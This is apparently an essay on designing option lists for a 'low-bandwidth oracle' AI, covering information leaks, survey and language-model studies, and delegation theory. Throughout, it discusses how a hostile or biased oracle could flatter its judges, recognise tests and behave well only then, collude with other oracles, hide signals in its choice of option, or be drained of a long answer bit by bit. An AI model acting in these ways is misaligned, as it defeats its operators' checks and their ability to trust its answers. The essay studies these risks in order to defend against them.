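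Missing options are harder for the oracle to interpret. Surgery may be missing because the doctors rejected it or because nobody thought of it. The second explanation is often right, because people leave out many options without noticing.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom expected little from attempts to control what an oracle learns. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, they ranked restricting its input below resetting it after each run, and even below running it inside several layers of simulated computers. An ideal reasoner would consider every possible explanation of a question and give more weight to those that a short computer program could express. No computer can do this exactly, but a superintelligent AI would come closer than its operators could. The operators therefore can't work out how much they reveal, and they may never discover their mistakes.

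This is a good reason not to rely on the oracle's ignorance, but a weaker reason to ignore leaks that the operators can see. The council can add "no change" to its list in a few seconds, whether or not the oracle could find subtler clues.

### People treat options as information

Survey researchers have studied leaks of this kind since the 1980s. Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985), in *Response scales*, asked 132 adults how much television they watched each day. Some answered on a low scale, which ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and others on a high scale, which ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". Only 16.2% of people given the low scale reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% of those given the high scale, although both scales let people report any amount.

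*Response alternatives* (Schwarz and Hippler, 1990) explains that survey respondents assume researchers know roughly how much television the public watches and have built the scale around that amount. Respondents therefore take the middle of the scale as typical and the ends as unusual, and those who feel like average viewers pick an answer near the middle.

In *Design of Web Questionnaires*, Toepoel, Vis and colleagues (2006) repeated the experiment online with 2,393 people from a panel representing the Dutch population. They also had a third group answer without a scale.

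| What people reported | Low scale | High scale | No scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2½ hours of television a day | 22.0% | 53.6% | 52.1% |
| More than 17 birthday parties a year | 25.6% | 44.6% | 39.4% |

For television, the high scale gave almost the same result as no scale, so most of the distortion came from the low one. The effect was weakest for days spent on holiday, which people can remember individually. Schwarz and Hippler also report that the effect disappeared when people could look through a television guide before answering. People seem to rely on the options mainly when they have little other information. Similarly, an oracle with good evidence about eight drugs would need clues from the doctors less than one guessing which research project a panel will admire.

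People also use the options to work out what a question means. When researchers asked how often people felt "really annoyed", those who saw a scale of low frequencies gave more serious examples of a typical annoyance. They apparently reasoned that a researcher who expected rare events must be asking about major ones. The U.S. Census Bureau similarly describes people in interviews as answering the question they think the interviewer meant to ask.

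The scale can also affect how readers interpret the answer. Experienced physicians were more likely to think a symptom occurring twice a week was serious if the patient had reported it on a low-frequency scale. Council members may make the same mistake with the oracle's answer. A 20% cut looks drastic at the end of their list but would look moderate on a list that went up to 50%.

The television scales gave people unreliable information because the researchers had chosen the two ranges to compare them. Operators can unintentionally mislead an oracle in the same way. For example, doctors who list only low doses out of habit may give the impression that they are treating children.

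The design of a rating scale also affects language models' answers. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) had five models rate texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 different scales. Changing one feature of the scale, such as its number of points, moved the average score by about a tenth of the scale's length. When the researchers divided the scale into low, middle and high, such a change also moved about 20% of texts into a different category. Detailed scoring instructions did not help.

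Some of this is rounding, because a model that would give a text 6 out of 20 can't express that on a scale with three points. But rounding can't explain the effect of negative numbers. Toxicity ratings changed most, especially when the researchers replaced a scale that started at zero or one with one that had zero in the middle. People also react to negative numbers. In a German survey, 34% of respondents placed their success in life in the lower half of a scale from 0 to 10, but only 13% did so when the scale ran from −5 to +5. Respondents took "not at all successful" to mean failure, rather than a lack of success, when it was paired with −5.

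### Guessing the question from the options

A test-taker who sees the multiple-choice options "styrofoam plates", "motor oil", "medicine" and "soda can" without the question might guess "soda can" because it is the only drink. A more thoughtful one might notice that the can is the only recyclable item, infer that the question was about recycling, and choose the same answer.

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested whether language models can choose the right answer without seeing the question. They gave four models only the options from three standard tests: ARC (school science), MMLU (mostly college subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a short passage). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model scored higher than it would have by always giving the most common answer letter. The largest gain over that baseline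 was 33 percentage points.

The models did not seem to be remembering the tests. When the researchers showed them the question but made all four options identical or blank, their scores fell to about the level of guessing. On ARC and MMLU, the models also did worse when they judged each option separately, so some of the clues came from comparing the options.

The researchers then asked Llama 2, one of the four models, to guess the missing ARC question before answering. In the 50 cases they examined where it went on to choose the right answer, 43 of its guesses made sense with one of the options, and 18 of those 43 had the same meaning as the original question. In the 50 cases they examined where it chose wrongly, none of its guesses matched the original.

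Later models are better at this. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) covers 12 models that write out their reasoning. Without the questions, GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, where random guessing gets about 25%. The models sometimes guessed the missing question in their reasoning. When they did so and then chose the right answer, the guess matched the original question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the 18 out of 43, because the earlier researchers made the model guess every time. The written reasoning may also not reflect how a model chose its answer, although it passed several standard checks.

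An AI can learn more from a list of options if it has been trained on similar lists. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on options without questions and tested it on options it had not seen. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, and 83% on a version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where guessing gets 50%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, training raised its score from 23% to 41%. So even if operators reset their oracle after each run, it may have learned their habits from lists they wrote earlier, if those lists are in its training data.

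A model that scores well without seeing the questions may have worked out what the test's writers wanted, or it may have used superficial clues. To distinguish these explanations, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, had three models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. If the answer was right but the guessed question was wrong, they concluded that the models had probably used a superficial clue. They found such clues in 21% of the questions in one of the 12 tests they examined. The method is imperfect, as its best automatic judge agreed with a human about 82% of the time.

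The options on an exam reveal more about the right answer than an operator's list can. Whoever writes an exam knows which option is right and invents the others to go with it, and the two kinds often read differently. The doctors don't know which of their treatments is best, so their wording can reveal only which one they believe is best, though the oracle may find that just as useful.

### When a leak helps

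Armstrong and O'Rourke welcome an oracle that can infer its operators' goals, because operators often want the oracle to know them. They compare this inference to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behaviour and works out which goals would explain it.

The oracle can use a list to infer the goals of the people who wrote it. For example, the doctors might list eight treatments, all of which patients can take at home. If the doctors cared only about curing people, and half of the promising treatments required a hospital stay, they would list eight home treatments by chance only once in 256 times. If they also wanted to keep hospital beds free, they would list eight home treatments nearly every time. An oracle that initially assigned equal probability to both explanations would now assign more than 99% to the one in which the doctors cared about beds.

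This could improve the oracle's answer. If two treatments have similar cure rates, it can choose the one whose complications would put fewer patients in hospital, even though nobody mentioned beds. It has a reason to do so only if its score depends on beds, perhaps because a panel of doctors will judge the overall result.

But the inference could easily be wrong. The doctors may have listed home treatments because one idea reminded them of the next, in which case the eight options are not eight separate pieces of evidence. Or the hospital may have run out of the other drugs. In either case, an oracle that assumes the doctors chose the options deliberately will give too much weight to hospital beds and too little to cures.

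Both people and language models readily guess at unstated goals. In a small study for *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (2025), 35 people read short scenes in which someone asked a question, then suggested what that person wanted. In 42% of their answers, they named a specific goal, often with details beyond getting the item, such as getting it for a friend. Language models were more likely to suggest personal preferences, such as a special diet. A waiter who guesses that a customer is avoiding milk can offer a useful alternative, but if the guess is wrong, the customer gets something they didn't want.

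An AI needs to see what it is choosing between, even when it isn't guessing about goals. In *ARC 'Challenge' Is Not That Challenging*, Borchmann (2025) compared showing models all the options together with having them consider each one separately. Seeing the options together raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on the harder part of ARC from 64% to 93%. Borchmann classed 31% of those questions as hardly answerable one option at a time. For example, if the question is which animal is heaviest, nobody can tell whether "puppy" is right without knowing whether the other options are lizards or horses.

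### Telling the judges what they want to hear

The oracle can use the same skill for sycophancy, telling its judges what they want to hear. It has an incentive to do this whenever its score depends on someone's opinion.

Suppose a panel of doctors will rate the chosen treatment out of 100. The best treatment deserves 70 and the panel's favourite deserves 64, but the panel will unknowingly add ten points to its favourite. An oracle that can identify the favourite will choose it, because 74 is more than 70. If the oracle has no information about which of the eight treatments the panel prefers, the expected bonus is the same small amount for each, so it chooses the best one. In this example, choosing the treatment it guesses is the favourite gives a higher expected rating only if that guess has more than about a 65% chance of being right.

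An oracle gains nothing from flattery if its score is simply the number of patients cured. Flattery is therefore a danger mainly when people score the answers by judgement, and those are the same questions for which Armstrong and O'Rourke hope the oracle will infer its operators' aims. The doctors want the oracle to know that they care about hospital beds but not that they are fond of one drug, and it can learn both from the same list.

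Recent experiments show how readily language models follow a hint. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) describes several studies in which a number in the instructions changed a model's estimate even though it had no bearing on the answer. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) tested this with models that had to report how many errors they found. Hints that were too high or too low changed their average counts as follows:

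| Model | Hint too high | Hint too low |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.8 | −1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | −5.3 | −8.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the hint in both directions, while Gemini 2.5 hardly reacted. GPT-5.4 reported fewer errors after either hint, but many fewer after the low one. The effect of a hint evidently varies a lot between models, so operators should test the one they plan to use.

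These results don't prove sycophancy. A model that follows a number may be giving the answer the operators seem to want, or it may be using the number as evidence, as people did with the television scales. Either way, the operators get part of their own guess back and may mistake it for independent support.

### An oracle with aims of its own

A leak can't add anything to the list, so what the oracle learns is dangerous only if the vetting missed something. Suppose every treatment on the doctors' list includes a kidney test but none includes a heart test, and one of the drugs slowly damages the heart. A hostile oracle with enough medical knowledge would recognise the drug. From the list, it would also learn that the doctors probably aren't watching for heart damage, so they may give the drug to many patients before anyone notices.

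The oracle may also recognise that a question is a test, because questions whose answers the operators already know may look different from real ones. For example, a list of well-known drugs for a well-known disease does not look much like a real request for help. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns against special test questions because the oracle could behave well only when it spots one.

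The paper recommends asking only questions that the operators could answer themselves, given enough time, and choosing which answers to check at random after the oracle has replied. The oracle then can't tell from a list whether anyone will check its answer, because nobody has decided yet. If operators check a thousand randomly chosen answers and find them all honest, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of its answers are dishonest. Such a low rate gives little protection if the oracle saves its one dishonest answer for the most important question. The method also rules out questions too hard for the operators to answer, and those are often the ones they most need an oracle for.

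Operators can also put the same question to several different oracles that can't communicate. A lie then works only if they all tell the same one. The paper considers this a rare case in which restricting the oracles' input is useful, because it can keep them from learning about one another's motives. But the list could undermine the method if one option stands out, perhaps because it comes first or has the longest description. Every oracle that wants to lie can then choose that option and expect the others to do the same.

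### What operators can hide

Operators who don't mind the oracle knowing their aim can state it. They can then focus on hiding which answer they hope for and which questions are tests.

The easiest precaution is to put the options in random order, since people often write their favourite first. If there are several oracles, each can get its own order, so that they can't coordinate by all choosing the first option. Shuffling doesn't help with the library budget, though, because anyone can put four percentages back in order.

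Order also affects answers directly. Schwarz and Hippler report that people who read a list tend to favour plausible options near the top, while people who hear it tend to favour those near the end. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) cites earlier research that found option order to be a major source of variation in language models' answers too. A single random order prevents the operators from deliberately favouring an option, but it may still favour one by accident. They can reduce this effect by asking the question in several orders and having a program show them only the most common answer. They still receive only one choice from the list, so the oracle can't use the extra runs to send them a longer message.

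An option that differs in kind from the others can give away the answer. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger describe a question about which object could best demonstrate a chemical reaction that gives off heat, with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as the options. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced it with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle. This is only one example, but it illustrates the standard rule that exam writers should make all the options similar in kind.

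*Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that language models consistently preferred "somewhat important" to "moderately important" and tended to avoid "rather important", although the three mean nearly the same thing. Doctors should therefore describe every treatment with the same phrases and the same level of detail. This means they must either research the less familiar drugs more thoroughly or leave out useful details about the familiar ones.

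It is hard to find every clue in a test's answer options. The test HellaSwag had so many problems that other researchers selected a better subset of its questions, called GoldenSwag. Models given the options without training on them did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, as intended. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the options, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and only 87% on HellaSwag, so GoldenSwag still had plenty of clues that a trained model could use.

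The council could go further and hide its decision to cut the library budget by adding "no change" and three increases as filler options. But the oracle may choose one of them. If it chooses an increase that the council would refuse to make, the council has to break its commitment to follow the answer, and may have no result with which to score the oracle. If the council would accept the increase, the option isn't really filler. Each added option also needs vetting.

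The AI may also be able to recognize fillers. MMLU-Pro used a language model to write extra wrong answers, increasing the usual number of options from four to ten. Chandak and colleagues' trained model did slightly better on it without seeing the questions than it had on MMLU, even though random guessing would now succeed only 10% of the time. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues found that the added options were often implausible, and that some were also correct. A second correct answer ruins an exam question, but a filler that turns out to be a good treatment is useful to doctors.

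Another approach is to have the list written by people who don't know its purpose. A pharmacist who is only asked to list antiviral drugs can't reveal which one the doctors prefer, but also can't think of treating the patient's family or keeping people out of hospital, because those ideas come from knowing the aim. The request for antivirals still reveals that the doctors suspect a virus. The doctors will also have to vet the list, and whatever they remove may show the AI what they fear.

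The AI can learn less about the operators from a list that already existed, such as the companies on a stock exchange, because the operators wrote none of the entries. But the operators still chose which list to use, and an investor who asks about mining companies has probably decided to buy shares in one.

Operators can test the list before the oracle sees it. They can give the options without the question to another AI, ideally one they trust, and ask it to guess the question, the authors' worries and the answer they would like. If it succeeds, they should rewrite the list. They learn less from a failure, because a more capable oracle might still succeed. Chandak and colleagues similarly note that their own trained model's score is only a minimum for how much the options give away.

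## Can operators get a longer list without thinking of every option?

Writing options one at a time is slow, and the list will lack whatever the operators fail to think of. They can partly avoid this by writing a rule that generates the options. Entries in Armstrong's contest for oracle questions combine two short lists, collect existing items, or divide a map into cells. Each method can produce a list far longer than anyone could write by hand.

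### Combining two short lists

In "Bug Finder", an entry in *Contest*, Wei Dai proposes asking the oracle for the most serious bug in a program. Each option pairs a location in the code with a type of bug, such as "buffer overflow", "insecure cryptography" or "other". Experts search the chosen location for that type of bug, and the oracle's score depends on how serious a bug they find.

The database program SQLite gives an idea of how long such a list would be. Its 2023 version has about 155,800 lines of code, not counting blank lines and comments. For the types of bug, operators could take the 25 in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), a ranking by the American non-profit that runs a standard catalogue of software flaws, and add "other". Pairing every line with every type gives

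155,800 × 26 = 4,050,800 options.

A choice among them carries about 22 bits, 17.2 to identify the line and 4.7 to identify the type. The operators had to write only one option themselves, "other".

The method saves so much work because each entry in one list can be combined with every entry in the other. An operator who writes two lists of 32 entries, 64 in all, gets 1,024 options.

The full catalogue had 956 types of flaw in October 2026, according to MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026). Using all of them would give about 149 million options but add only five bits. Even that list would have gaps, since the October release added 16 new types after 20 years of work on the catalogue. But "other" covers a gap better here than "none of these" does on a list of treatments, because experts who get the answer "line 40,212, other" still know where to look.

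A generated list can therefore contain an answer that nobody has thought of. SQLite has 590 times as much test code as program code, so any serious bug that remains is probably one that nobody thought to test for. A list of every line in the program still includes the line with that bug.

One suggestion on the contest page is to use existing fault-finding software to estimate where the bugs are. If operators kept only the most suspicious 1% of SQLite's lines, they would have about 40,500 options, or 15 bits. But they would lose every bug in lines the software rated harmless, and those may be the bugs they most need an oracle to find.

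### Collecting items that already exist

The entry "Overlooked Comment" asks for the most underrated comment on the forum LessWrong, and its options are all the comments ever posted there. Judges read the oracle's choice along with a few random comments, without knowing which is which, and say how much karma (the forum's score from readers' votes) each one deserves. If the chosen comment has 2 karma and the judges' average is 40, the oracle scores 38.

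The oracle can't add a word to any comment, but nobody has checked the comments for danger. They were all public already, which is some reassurance, though a harmful comment that nobody noticed becomes more dangerous once an oracle recommends it. Anyone can also add an option by posting a comment, unless operators include only comments posted before they announced the question.

In another entry, the oracle chooses which paragraph from a collection of AI safety research most deserves further thought. A team studies that paragraph for a fixed time, perhaps three months, and rates its progress against a sensible baseline. The entrant's example is a paragraph with a dangerous hidden assumption in an otherwise promising approach. In the prize-winning "Plan Criticism", somebody had to think of a flaw before the oracle could choose it, but here the oracle can direct people to a flaw nobody has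 noticed, because the paragraph containing it is already an option. The oracle can't tell them what is wrong with the paragraph, so they might still miss the flaw. The entrant also admitted that the score rewards apparent insight, which may not be real.

After the contest closed, someone suggested giving the researchers more information. The oracle would highlight the flawed lines in a design and show up to three paragraphs from earlier research that come closest to explaining the problem. It could also attach a label from a fixed list, such as "this is just an analogy". The idea is that even an unforeseen flaw probably resembles something people have seen before. But three paragraphs chosen from a million can carry about 57 bits, not counting the highlighted lines or the label. Nobody could read every set of three in advance to check what the paragraphs might suggest together.

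The doctors treating the new disease could use a national list of approved drugs. If it has 2,000 drugs and each comes in five standard doses, they get 10,000 options, or about 13 bits, without thinking of any drug themselves. The list might include an old antibiotic that none of them would have considered. So the best option could be much better than anything they would have written down, though it can't be a drug that nobody has made.

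### Dividing a map or a range

In the entry "Evacuation!", the question is where the next natural disaster will strike. The options are sets of neighbourhoods to evacuate, and the score is the actual benefit of the evacuation minus its cost.

On a map of a city with 100 neighbourhoods, the entry lets the oracle choose any combination of neighbourhoods to evacuate. Each one is either evacuated or left alone, so the answer carries one bit per neighbourhood, or 100 bits in total. The list therefore has 2¹⁰⁰ options, a number with 31 digits. If the oracle could pick only one neighbourhood, the list would have 100 options and the answer would carry 6.6 bits.

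Operators can shorten this list without rewriting the map. If they allow at most three neighbourhoods, about 167,000 options remain, or 17 bits. If the neighbourhoods form a ten-by-ten grid and the oracle must choose a single rectangular block, there are 3,025 options, or just under 12 bits. Floods and fires tend to affect adjacent areas, so limiting the oracle to a rectangle may lose little, but it would be a poor choice for a disaster that strikes two distant places.

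Operators can divide a range of numbers in the same way. One entry has the oracle predict a price by picking from a list of plausible prices. Halving the width of the cells doubles the number of options and adds one bit.

The cells should be no finer than the score can distinguish. If the doctors can't measure any difference between the effects of 41 mg and 42 mg of a drug, the oracle loses nothing by choosing either, so it could use the choice to send a hidden signal. "Bug Finder" has the same weakness. If naming any of ten neighbouring lines would lead the experts to the same bug, the oracle could send about three bits through its choice of line. Operators could remove most of this freedom by listing whole functions (named blocks of code) instead of single lines.

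### Vetting by rule

These lists are too long for anyone to vet one option at a time. At ten seconds each, the four million options for SQLite would take one person more than five years. The operators instead have to find a single reason why all the options are safe.

There is a fairly good argument that every option in "Bug Finder" is safe. Whichever line the oracle picks, the experts read some code and look for a bug. If that is safe for one line, it is probably safe for the others. Within the search itself, the worst a hostile oracle can do is waste the experts' time on a minor bug while a serious one remains.

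Wei Dai noted that people could use the answers for attack as well as defence. Operators vetting this list therefore also have to decide who will see the answer after the search and what those people may do with it. This takes much less time than reading four million options but is just as important.

The rule is harder to write when the options lead to different consequences. Operators can use a rule to remove military bases and opposition politicians' homes from Wei Dai's crime-prediction list, but they need a map that marks every base and an up-to-date list of addresses. They also have to think of the exceptions, and if they forget embassies, every embassy stays on the list. Even if only one option in a million is harmful, a list of four million will have about four, and a hostile oracle can choose one of them.

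A longer list doesn't make scoring easier. The operators still need experts to judge the bug, or judges to read the comments. They also still choose the categories, which limits the answers the oracle can give. An operator who lists only lines of code can't learn from the oracle that the real danger is an employee with a weak password.

### Places to look and plans to follow

A 22-bit answer can lead experts to a bug because it only has to identify the line, and they can read the rest of what they need in the program. A short answer can also point them to a comment, a paragraph or a basement to inspect. But a new plan doesn't exist anywhere yet, so the answer has to contain all of it.

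Operators could generate 1,000 plans by combining ten organisations, ten actions and ten targets, with results such as "the health ministry funds hospitals" and "the fire service taxes schools". Many would be absurd, and even the sensible ones would leave out the amount of money, the timing and the purpose, which largely determine whether a plan works. For this reason Wei Dai's "Consequentialist", which asks for the best course of action, relies on a list that people have written.

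New plans are easier to generate when a few standard parts can describe most of what matters about a plan. For example, one contest entry gives the oracle a list of the chemical elements and many compounds. The oracle can describe a new material by naming up to seven of them, with a percentage for each. The operators try to make the material and auction the rights to it, and the oracle's score rises with the price.

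Even if the ingredients are limited to the 118 elements and the percentages to whole numbers, there are about 6 × 10¹⁹ recipes with exactly seven ingredients, so an answer can carry about 66 bits. Most of these recipes describe materials that nobody has considered. A list usually prevents this kind of originality, which also makes the answers nearly impossible to vet. Each ingredient is harmless as a word on a list, but no simple rule separates the safe mixtures from the dangerous ones. The score makes this worse. Someone replied that the oracle's best strategy would be to invent something obviously very dangerous, so that several governments would bid to keep it from one another.

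### Splitting a large question

Operators can also cover many possible answers by asking several small questions. Ten yes-or-no answers can pick out one of 1,024 options, because each answer halves the number that remain.

The contest entrant who asked what was most likely to kill him planned to do something like this. His first list was disease, accident, murder and "other", and he would then "repeat to drill down". If each list has four entries, four rounds can distinguish 256 causes of death. He would write only 16 entries, because he needs a new list only for the branch the oracle chose. If it answers "disease", he doesn't have to think of types of accident.

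But someone has to define each division. If a man has a stroke on a ladder and falls to his death, it isn't obvious whether he died of disease or in an accident. If the oracle draws the line differently from the person asking, its answer will send that person down the wrong branch, and every later answer will be about the wrong thing. The chance of an error also grows with each question. If each of ten answers has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time.

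### Answers that are safe only on their own

When operators combine five-bit answers from two oracles, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, some pairs of answers from the list may be unsafe even if each answer is safe on its own.

For example, the doctors might have 32 drugs that are each safe on their own. They ask one oracle which drug to give in the morning and another which to give in the evening. The two answers can produce 1,024 combinations, but the doctors have vetted only the individual drugs. Two drugs that each thin the blood slightly could together cause dangerous bleeding.

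Two oracles' answers can combine into a harmful message by accident, but Armstrong and O'Rourke are mainly concerned about collusion. Each oracle would get more reward from being released than from answering correctly, so both have a reason to contribute half of such a message. The operators should therefore check the first oracle's answer, reward it and shut it down before they run the second. That way, the first oracle is rewarded for getting its own part right.

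Waiting also reduces the vetting. Once the doctors know the morning drug, they have to check only the 32 combinations that include it. Together with the 32 drugs they checked at the start, that makes 64 checks instead of more than a thousand.

The method works only if each part can be tested on its own. The doctors can give patients the morning drug for a month and see whether it helps. If they had instead numbered all 1,024 combinations and asked for the first five binary digits of the best one, they could not test the answer on its own. Those digits only identify a block of 32 combinations, and to find out whether it was the right block, the doctors would also have to try treatments from the other blocks.

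Scoring each part separately can also miss the best combination. If one drug cures 50% of patients, while two others each cure 20% alone but 80% together, the first oracle will name the drug that cures 50%. The second can then only find the best partner for that drug. To find the better pair, the doctors would have to score both answers together, which would let the oracles collude.

Splitting also takes time. If each answer takes a month to score, ten yes-or-no questions take ten months, while a single choice from 1,024 options takes one. To avoid the wait, a contest entrant proposed adapting the counterfactual oracle, which gets its reward only when nobody reads its answer. Each oracle in a series picks from a short list, and the operators read nearly all the answers without ever scoring them. Occasionally they hide an answer and try a randomly chosen option instead. If the oracle had picked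 that option, they reward it according to the result. With 1% of answers hidden, a series of ten will finish uninterrupted about 90% of the time. But the complete series may be as long as an ordinary written answer, so the short lists no longer provide much protection, and safety depends on the oracles not caring what happens when people read their answers.

### One bit at a time

Someone who wants a longer answer can deliberately get around the limit. Spenser N, a commenter on LessWrong, pointed out that a user could get a whole computer program from a yes-or-no oracle by asking whether its first bit is 1, then its second, and so on. He concluded that limiting the oracle's answers has no real safety benefit.

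The trick works for any text. Suppose a user wants a recipe for lemon cake. Five bits can encode 32 symbols, enough for the alphabet, a space and some punctuation. If the recipe starts with "lemon", its first letter is l, the twelfth in the alphabet, or 01100 in binary, so the oracle answers "no, yes, yes, no, no". A recipe of 500 characters takes 2,500 questions. A person asking one a minute would need about 42 hours, but a computer program could ask them automatically.

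*Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (2019) gives a similar but precise result about privacy in a database that answers only with counts, such as how many people in a village own a dog. No one can single out a person from one count, or from a number of counts proportional to the logarithm of the population. But if the number of counts grows even slightly faster than that, a fixed set of them can be enough to single someone out.

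The attack starts with a description that fits one person in a thousand. In a village of a thousand people, it will fit exactly one of them about 37% of the time. The attacker then asks how many people fit the description and own a dog, how many fit it and wear glasses, and so on. If only one villager fits, each count is 0 or 1. Each answer is harmless on its own, but the attacker has chosen questions whose answers together describe that villager.

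Spenser N's objection shows that limiting each answer isn't enough, but his conclusion goes too far. Operators who follow Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule have to score each answer before asking the next question, so they could not get much of the cake recipe this way. Nobody can tell whether "no" was the right first bit of a recipe without seeing the rest, so an oracle that only maximizes its score has no incentive to answer such a question well. The objection is much stronger against a system that lets its users ask whatever they like, because only their own restraint enforces the rule.

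Operators therefore need to limit the total as well. With a limit of 100 bits, they could ask a hundred yes-or-no questions, ten questions with 1,024 options each, or four questions that use the SQLite list. A single limit has to cover everyone who can share answers. If ten users each get 100 bits and share their answers, they have 1,000 bits between them, enough for 200 characters of the recipe.

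Nobody knows how large a budget is safe. One contest entrant suggested asking the oracle how few bits it would need to do significant harm if it were malevolent. He thought the answer might establish a safety limit, because if the oracle would lie about this, people probably shouldn't read any of its answers. But the operators can't tell whether it has lied, and they couldn't score the answer without letting an oracle try to do such harm.

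## Which options should be left off when the chooser may want something else?

Suppose the doctors have settled on one drug and want the oracle to choose each patient's dose, from 0 to 100 mg. Any kidney damage from the drug takes years to appear, so the doctors can score the oracle only on how quickly the infection clears. The oracle therefore always prefers a dose 30 mg higher than is best for the patient. The doctors can't correct the score, but they can leave the highest doses off the list.

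Economists call this a delegation problem. Bengt Holmström introduced it in 1977, as Ball and Gao (2023) recount in *Benefiting from Bias*. A principal has to make a decision that depends on something only an agent knows. Their aims differ somewhat, and the principal can't use payments to align them, so the principal fixes a set of permitted actions and the agent takes whichever it likes best. Here the operators are the principal, the AI is the agent, and the option set *L* is the permitted set. A longer list lets the operators use more of what the AI knows, but gives the AI more room to pursue its own aims.

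### Where to put the limit

Let θ be the best dose for a patient, on a scale where 1 means 100 mg. The doctors know only that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The oracle has the exact value of θ but aims for a dose of θ + *b*, where the bias *b* is 0.3. If the patient gets dose *a*, the doctors' loss is (*a* − θ)², so an error twice as large is four times as bad.

Suppose the doctors permit any dose up to a cap, *c*. The oracle chooses θ + *b* if that is below the cap, and *c* otherwise. The cap therefore affects only patients whose best dose is above *c* − *b*, and they all get *c*. Ball and Gao show that the best cap equals the average best dose among these patients. Their best doses are spread evenly between *c* − *b* and 1, so

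*c* = (*c* − *b* + 1)/2, which gives *c* = 1 − *b*.

With a bias of 0.3, the highest dose on the list should be 70 mg. A patient who needs 20 mg then gets 50, and everyone who needs 40 mg or more gets 70. The 30% of patients who need more than 70 mg can't get the right dose, but those who need between 40 and 70 mg get a smaller overdose than the oracle would otherwise have given them.

To find the expected loss, take the two groups separately. A share 1 − 2*b* of patients get the oracle's favourite dose, at a loss of *b*² each. For the other 2*b*, the errors are spread evenly between −*b* and *b*, which gives an average loss of *b*²/3. The total is

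(1 − 2*b*)*b*² + 2*b* × *b*²/3 = *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

Without a cap, every patient gets *b* too much, and the loss is *b*². Doctors who ignore the oracle should give everyone 50 mg, which gives an expected loss of 1/12.

| Bias | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with no limit | Loss if the doctors decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
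| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.3, an oracle with no limit is worse than no oracle, but an oracle with the right cap is better than either. At a bias of 0.5, the right cap is 50 mg. Without a cap, the oracle would choose at least that much for every patient, so with the cap it gives everyone 50 mg, which the doctors could have done without it.

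The doctors don't have to list many doses to get this benefit. An oracle with a bias of 0.3 never chooses less than 30 mg, so they lose nothing by starting the list there. If they offer only 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 mg, the expected loss is 0.0543, compared with 0.0540 if they offer every dose up to 70 mg. With only 30, 50 and 70 mg, the loss is 0.0553.

### Closer aims, wider lists

The cap rises as the bias falls. Holmström showed more generally that, if the permitted set must be an unbroken range, an agent whose aims are closer to the principal's should get more discretion. Mark Armstrong and John Vickers (2008), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, note that later writers have called this the "ally principle". (This is not the Armstrong who designed the low-bandwidth oracle.) By this principle, operators can offer an oracle a wider list if they have good evidence that its aims are close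 to theirs.

An unbroken range, or interval, is not always the best permitted set. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) worked out when it is, and showed that an interval is best if the agent's aims are close enough to the principal's. According to Armstrong and Vickers, the most important condition is that the agent's preferred action responds to the facts about as strongly as the principal's does. The biased oracle meets this condition, because when a patient needs 10 mg more, the dose it prefers also rises by 10 mg.

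Leaving out some doses can reduce the loss when the oracle is timid. Suppose it moves only a fifth as far from 50 mg as it should, so it wants 60 mg for a patient who needs 100 mg and 40 mg for one who needs none. If the doctors permit every dose, their expected loss is 0.053. If they permit only 25 and 75 mg, the oracle has to choose a dose well above or below 50 mg, and the loss falls to 0.021. Adding 50 mg to those two would raise the loss to 0.083, because the oracle would then give everyone 50 mg.

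The ally principle can also fail in such cases. Armstrong and Vickers report Alonso and Matouschek's finding that an agent with closer aims may deserve less discretion when the best set of options to allow is not an interval.

### Leaving out the compromise

Operators may also need to leave middle options off the list when only a few answers could be right. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) gives the example of a jury that is unsure whether a defendant committed murder but certain he did not commit manslaughter. Jurors who want to reach some verdict may convict him of manslaughter as a compromise. Judges prevent this by telling jurors to convict on a charge only if they agree he committed that offence.

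The same thing can happen with doses. Suppose half of the patients need 100 mg and the rest need none, and the oracle still wants to give each patient 30 mg too much. If the only options are 0 and 100 mg, the oracle chooses correctly every time. If the doctors add 50 mg, the oracle gives it to the patients who need none, because 50 is closer than 0 to the 30 mg it wants for them.

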